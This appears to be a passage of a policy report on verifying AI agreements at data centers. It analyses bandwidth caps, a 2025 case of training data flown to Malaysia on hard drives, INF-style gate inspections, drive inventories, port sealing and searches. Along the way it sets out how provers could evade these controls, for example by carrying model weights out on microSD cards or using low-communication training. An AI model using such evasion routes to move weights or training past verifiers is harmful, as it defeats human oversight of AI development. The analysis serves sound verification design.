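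A large site that serves the public therefore needs caps on its pods. The verifier would have to install and protect about 1,560 limiters inside the building and make sure the pods have no other way to communicate. Scher and Thiergart suggest shielding each pod against radio signals, because a hidden wireless device as fast as a 5G phone could be enough for distributed training. A boundary cap is easier to justify at a site that declares only research and has little to send out. The verifier can then base the limit on the site's needs, as with a limit on weight export, instead of multiplying a standard allowance by the number of GPUs.

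### Whether a determined prover could evade the cap

Rahman simulated a training run of 10^25 operations on many small sites. Reducing the sites' connections from 100 Mb/s to 10 Mb/s raised the hardware cost from $30.7 million to $2.79 billion. But he considers both bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring too easy to evade. The objection again concerns unregistered sites, whose internet connections a government could slow only by also restricting many unrelated customers.

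The verifier can make capped links a condition of operating a declared site. The cap also limits joint training with an undeclared partner, because the updates still have to pass through the declared site's link. Rahman's cost figures support caps, since reducing the bandwidth tenfold made the same run about 90 times more expensive. But each simulated site had its own connection and no more computing power than 16 H100 GPUs, so the figures do not apply directly to large data centers. They are more relevant to pods than to a cap around 200,000 GPUs.

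Even a perfectly enforced pod cap allows training inside the pod. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 128 H100s perform about 5 × 10^16 operations per second. They could match the total computation used to train Covenant-72B in about 110 days without exchanging data with another pod. Smaller pods would reduce this risk but make serving large models less efficient. A prover could also train many separate models at once in different pods, because the cap only prevents pods from efficiently combining their computing power to train one model.

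Some kinds of training also need much less communication between pods. LoRA, for example, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. If the added weights are 0.1 percent of a 405-billion-parameter model, an uncompressed update is 0.81 GB and takes less than two hours to send over a 1 Mb/s link. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which the cap has to allow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither method and warn that the cap may not be effective against them. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about synthetic data. If most of the computing for a new model goes into writing its training text, capped pods could do that work at full speed and leave the training to machines elsewhere.

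An agreement might also need to distinguish permitted from forbidden inference, which a cap cannot do. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya expects coarse measures, such as the share of computing that goes into training, will not be enough to prevent covert AI development or deployment. A pod running an approved model and a pod running a forbidden one can have the same traffic. To tell them apart, the verifier would need to recompute some of the outputs, using records like those from the gateway device. The cap would still be useful in the years before such checks are ready, because it doesn't require access to the prover's model or its users' data.

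## Hard drives flown to Malaysia and what guarding the gate would take

Meters, taps and caps act only on data that travels over a link, so they don't affect a hard drive that someone carries through the door. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes one such case. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, because the United States restricts the sale of such chips to China. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers and later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including model parameters.

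The company flew the drives because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. Its engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the datasets and the training program, since major changes would be hard to make once the data was abroad. The company had used the same data center the year before, through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the engineers had carried the drives in one piece of luggage. In 2025 they divided the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. Nvidia and its sellers had begun to check more strictly who was using the chips, so the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity, and the company registered one with three Malaysian directors.

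Meters on every cable into that data center would have recorded neither the dataset nor the model. An internet transfer would have been much easier to notice. Sending 80 TB over two months would have added about 1.3 TB a day. By Cankaya's estimates, a text service with 2,400 GPUs (300 servers with eight each) receives about 1.5 TB of prompts a day, so the transfer would have nearly doubled inbound traffic at a site that only served users.

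Huang and Lin give 80 TB as the total for all 60 drives, or about 1.3 TB per drive, but some outlets reported a much larger shipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* took 80 TB to be the content of each drive and multiplied it by 60 to get 4.8 PB. That is implausible because the largest hard drives on the market at the time held 36 TB. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes a TechRadar headline about "massive petabyte data transfers".

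### Malaysia's response and the 2026 rules

Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that it was checking whether anyone had broken a domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry added that AI servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions. Later that year, under pressure from Washington, Malaysia introduced export controls on advanced AI chips of US origin.

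In November 2026, Malaysia's government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning new data centers would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs. The list does not mention storage media or network links. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, a Malaysian cloud company that allegedly gave Chinese users access to Nvidia chips. He said he could not see which law would apply if the company bought the chips for its own data centers. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites an earlier New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a site in the Malaysian state of Johor.

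The United States acted the same month. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around its chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the main provisions, which took effect on November 19:

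- Suppliers need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.
- Computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with.
- Data centers that are networked to work as one count as a single site.
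- Data centers that already provide that much computing to such companies have 90 days to obtain a license.
- Exports of these chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now generally need a license, with an exclusion for buyers headquartered in the United States.

An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. If the 300 servers in Malaysia had eight H100s each, their total was more than three times the threshold. If they had eight of the older A100s each, which score 4,992, their total was 11.98 million units, just under it. Huang and Lin do not say which chips the servers contained.

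The rule would apply to the Malaysian arrangement whether the data arrived by plane or by fiber, because it covers the chips and the customer. It does not cover sending the trained model home. It also formally removed a separate export category for model weights, which was part of a 2025 rule that the government had already decided not to enforce. Enforcement depends on suppliers and data centers knowing who the customer is, and the company in the 2025 case had a local entity and an offshore parent between itself and the servers.

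Malaysia's trade minister told data center operators to comply with US AI chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Days later, Malaysia advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). These measures may make such rentals harder to arrange, but they rely on checking customers, and a state that trains models in its own data center has no outside customer to check.

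### The speed and capacity of a suitcase

The formula for transfer times also works for luggage. If the trip took 24 hours from door to door, the effective rate was:

80 × 10^12 bytes × 8 / 86,400 seconds = 7.4 Gb/s

Sending the same data over two months requires a steady 123 Mb/s, a sixtieth of that rate. Copying the data at each end reduces the flight's time advantage. At 200 megabytes per second per drive, filling all 60 drives at once takes just under two hours, but filling them one after another takes more than four and a half days.

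The drives in the suitcases were small by current standards. Seagate introduced a 36 TB hard drive in January 2025, and Kioxia announced a solid-state drive of almost 246 TB six months later. Cloud companies also lend customers rugged storage boxes for moving data in bulk, and Microsoft's larger box holds 525 TB. A microSD card the size of a fingernail can hold 2 TB. The table shows how many of each it would take to carry a petabyte or Kimi K3's full training checkpoint, calculated earlier as 33.6 TB.

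| Carrier | Capacity | Effective rate of one on a 24-hour trip | Needed for 1 PB | Needed for the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drive in the Malaysia shipment | 1.33 TB | 0.12 Gb/s | 750 | 26 |
| microSD card | 2 TB | 0.19 Gb/s | 500 | 17 |
| Large hard drive | 36 TB | 3.3 Gb/s | 28 | 1 |
| Large solid-state drive | 246 TB | 23 Gb/s | 5 | 1 |
| Microsoft's transfer box | 525 TB | 49 Gb/s | 2 | 1 |

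The four-bit weights of Kimi K3, about 1.4 TB, would fit on one microSD card. Sixty of the large solid-state drives would hold 14.7 PB, and carrying them on a 24-hour trip would move data at an average of about 1.4 Tb/s. That is more than twice the 600 Gb/s that Cankaya estimates for all the text leaving a site with 200,000 GPUs. Amazon used to offer a shipping container on a truck that held 100 PB.

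### Which flows suit physical transport

A training dataset is well suited to being carried on hard drives. It has to arrive only once, the company can prepare it in advance, and a day's delay hardly matters in a project that takes months. A checkpoint is even better suited because it is usually smaller. The engineers in the Malaysian case brought back less than a hundredth of the data they had taken there.

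Even an uncompressed update for a trillion-parameter model fits on one drive, so how often two sites can synchronize depends on how long the trip takes. If they swap drives by plane once a day and a training step takes ten seconds, each site completes 8,640 steps between exchanges, compared with 500 in the original DiLoCo experiment. Covenant-72B needed roughly 6,190 exchanges, which would take about 17 years at that rate. Flying drives between distant sites is therefore a poor way to train one model jointly with the methods published so far.

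Sites close to each other could exchange training updates by van. The three Google data centers around Council Bluffs, for example, are about 15 miles apart. If copying, driving and loading took 45 minutes in all, the sites could exchange updates every 270 steps, which is within the range that researchers have tested. Delivering a 1 TB update in that time is equivalent to sending it over a 3 Gb/s link. But a van would have to leave each site 32 times a day, or about 2,900 times in three months, so inspectors at the gate would have many chances to notice.

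The sites could also avoid frequent exchanges by doing different work. One could generate training text and send it to another in a single shipment, or each could train a specialist version of the same starting model for the developer to combine at the end. The second method, which researchers have tried on small models, needs only a few shipments, but the specialist models don't exchange updates during training, so the result is not equivalent to one large synchronized run.

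### Resident inspectors at two missile plants

The most direct response is to station inspectors at the gate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It also let each country keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. They could watch the exits and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant.

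*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history, explains why the Americans wanted this. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25.

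The inspectors at Votkinsk did not need to examine everything that left:

1. Everything large enough to contain a banned missile had to use one exit. The plant could have at most two others, which sensors monitored.
2. The Soviets declared each large shipment before it reached the gate.
3. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile, it could leave.
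4. If a shipment contained a missile, they could measure the canister and produce an image of its contents.
5. Eight times a year, they could look inside an open canister of their choice.

The Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile.

| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Up to 30 Americans, of whom a contractor supplied up to 23 | Up to 30 Soviets |
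| Perimeter | 4.7 km | About 3.2 km |
| Main concern | An SS-20 disguised as an SS-25 | Pershing II rocket motors |
| Traffic | Road vehicles and missile railcars | 400 to 500 vehicles a week |
| Main equipment | CargoScan, an X-ray machine for railcars | Measuring tape and a fixed rod |

Inspections began in July 1988, but CargoScan was not ready until early 1990. In the meantime, the Americans relied on measurements and on looking into canisters. In late February 1990, Soviet officials raised objections about X-ray safety, storing the images on magnetic tape and the procedures for joint operation.

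On March 1, a railcar with a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets refused to let it go through the scanner. It stood in a building in the American compound until March 9, when the Soviets opened the canister for the inspectors and then removed the railcar without a scan. Two more railcars left the same day after only a manual inspection. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to the plant. The experts agreed on changes to the procedures after five days of talks, and CargoScan was scanning railcars by the end of the month. Lifflander (2015) describes the episode as a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

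This experience is politically encouraging for gate control. Two hostile states accepted foreign inspectors outside working weapons plants, and the arrangement survived a serious dispute. But a verifier should not count on having every instrument when an agreement takes effect, since the Americans went the first 20 months without the machine they considered essential.

Gate inspections also could not account for missiles that had left before the inspections began. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-23, another missile the treaty banned, and in 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had some. The Soviet Union had supplied them before the treaty. A model that leaves a data center before inspectors arrive presents the same problem, except that its owner can make more copies of it.

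### Why a drive is harder to control than a missile stage

The INF inspectors could ignore most traffic because a missile stage is so large. At Magna, they initially looked for cargo longer than 3.68 meters and wider than 1.02 meters. A cylinder of that size, the space needed for one Pershing II stage, has a volume of about 3,000 liters. It would hold roughly 7,700 standard hard drives of about 0.4 liters each, or 277 PB at 36 TB per drive. Inspectors at a data center could not use a similar size limit to decide which vehicles to ignore. They would also have to check people, and the INF Treaty gave nobody the right to search the pockets of the plant's workers.

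An X-ray image reveals much less about a drive. CargoScan could tell the two missiles apart by a difference of 20 centimeters, but a drive with a stolen model looks and weighs the same as a blank one. Inspectors would have to read the drive to check whether it was empty, and if the prover had encrypted the data, they would see only random-looking bytes.

Drives also enter and leave data centers for ordinary reasons. Suppose a site with 200,000 GPUs has 25,000 servers with eight drives each, and 1.5 percent of the drives fail in a year. The operator replaces 3,000 drives a year, or about eight a day. If one of the discarded drives carried a model, inspectors who looked inside eight a year, as the Americans did with missile canisters, would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it.

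Removing a missile from a plant reduces the plant's stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Data center inspectors also have to watch for both datasets coming in and models going out, whereas the INF inspectors watched only what left. Failing to catch one extra SS-20 would not have changed the military balance much, but if inspectors miss a single checkpoint, the recipient can run it on as many chips as it has.

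### Inventories and destroyed drives

An agreement could require the prover to register every drive by serial number and account for it from delivery to disposal. Inspectors could then check a sample of racks against the list, and the prover would have to explain any drive that was missing or unlisted. This would have worked against a shipment like the one to Malaysia, because someone would have had to bring 60 unregistered drives through the gate and connect them to the servers. These checks would not detect data copied between registered drives.

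Inventories also produce false alarms. In July 2004, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, suspended most of its work after staff could not find two disks of classified data. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed and that the laboratory had only recorded bar codes for them. Los Alamos tracked far fewer classified disks than the 200,000 drives in the example. A verifier would need an agreed procedure for missing drives, like the one for meter anomalies, so that a clerical error does not lead to an accusation of cheating.

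Destruction is simpler to check, because if no drive may leave intact, the inspectors don't need to know what is on it. Large operators already destroy drives to protect customers' data. Google, for example, crushes or shreds drives that it cannot reliably erase. The fragments have to be small, because a memory chip can survive in a large one. The US National Security Agency requires machines that destroy solid-state memory to reduce it to particles of two millimeters or less. Destroying 3,000 drives a year at $2,000 each would cost $6 million, less than 0.1 percent of the price of a $9.3 billion site.

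Erasing a drive or throwing away its encryption key is cheaper but gives the verifier much less assurance. The prover could have kept a copy of the key, and the verifier would have to rely on the drive's own software to report whether the erasure worked. New drives pose the same problem. Inspectors could overwrite each one before installation, but a modified drive might report less capacity than it has and keep data in the rest. It would be better for the verifier to choose at random which drives from a delivery go into the servers and which ones its technicians take apart.

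### Blocked ports and a loading room

A drive is useful only when it is connected to a machine. The verifier could therefore ask the prover to remove or fill unused ports and put seals on the racks, so that nobody can add or remove a drive without leaving a trace. Disabling the ports in software would not be enough, since the prover controls the software.

Blocking one type of storage device still leaves people able to copy data onto others. In 2008, the US military banned USB drives after a worm spread through its classified networks from an infected drive. Little more than a year later, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents onto rewritable CDs, using computers that still had working disc burners. A data center's rule would have to cover every connector that can carry data, including network sockets and the slots for the servers'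 own drives.

The prover would still need a legal way to bring in data on drives and take it out. An agreement could provide a loading room near the gate, containing the only machines with open ports:

1. The prover declares a shipment in advance, with the number of drives, their serial numbers and a hash of the data.
2. Inspectors check the serial numbers at the gate and accompany the drives to the loading room.
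3. The data passes from the drives through a gateway device into the internal network, so the verifier receives the same hashes as for data from a cable.
4. The drives stay in the building or go to the shredder.

For an export, the machines in the loading room would write the declared file to a new drive, and the verifier would seal the drive for the journey. This would make a legitimate shipment as easy to account for as a transfer over a metered link. Encrypting the drives, as the Security Level 5 draft requires, would not help the verifier, because the owner has the key.

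### Searches, cameras and staff

Searches would probably find a box of hard drives but are much less likely to find a memory card, which is smaller than a coin and contains very little metal. Workers might accept a metal detector every day but not a body search by foreign officials. The prover would also want to search the inspectors, since they could carry a model out as easily as anyone else.

In 2016, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked for the National Security Agency, and seized devices holding an estimated 50 TB of data. Not all of it was classified, but Martin had taken secret material home for about two decades. That much storage could hold 35 copies of the four-bit Kimi K3. Martin had to get past the security of an agency that wanted to stop him, whereas a prover that wanted to export a model could have its own guards do it.

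Cameras may work better than searches against small storage media, because copying takes time. At 100 megabytes per second, writing 1.4 TB to a memory card takes almost four hours, and the card has to stay connected to a machine throughout. But a camera pointed at a rack cannot show what a device inside a closed server is doing, so its main use would be to confirm that racks stay closed and to record who opens them. If the verifier controls the cameras and the recordings, reviewers would have to examine only the minutes when a seal was broken.

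Those openings would be frequent at a large site. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 failures a day among 200,000 GPUs. If each failure and each of the eight daily drive replacements needed an inspector for half an hour, the repairs would take 52 hours of inspectors' time a day, which means more than two inspectors on duty at all times. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so the repairs alone would occupy 11 members of a team the size of the one at Votkinsk.

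Searching people would require more staff. If 500 people left the building each day and each search took two minutes, searching them would take almost 17 hours a day, and twice that if the inspectors also searched people on arrival. A team of 30 could manage both sets of searches and run a loading room, but it would have few people left for the loading dock, the fence and the cameras. The United States needed more inspection staff as it signed more treaties. Harahan, in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, reports that its inspection agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994.

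An agreement could reduce the work by letting failed equipment stay in place until a weekly repair day. Inspectors could then prepare, bring in extra staff and keep the racks sealed for the other six days. The operator would lose some computing. If 96 GPUs failed every day and each waited three and a half days on average, about 340 would be out of service at any time, or 0.17 percent of the site. If each failed GPU disabled its whole server, the loss could reach 1.3 percent, but this might still cost the operator less than having inspectors present at every repair.
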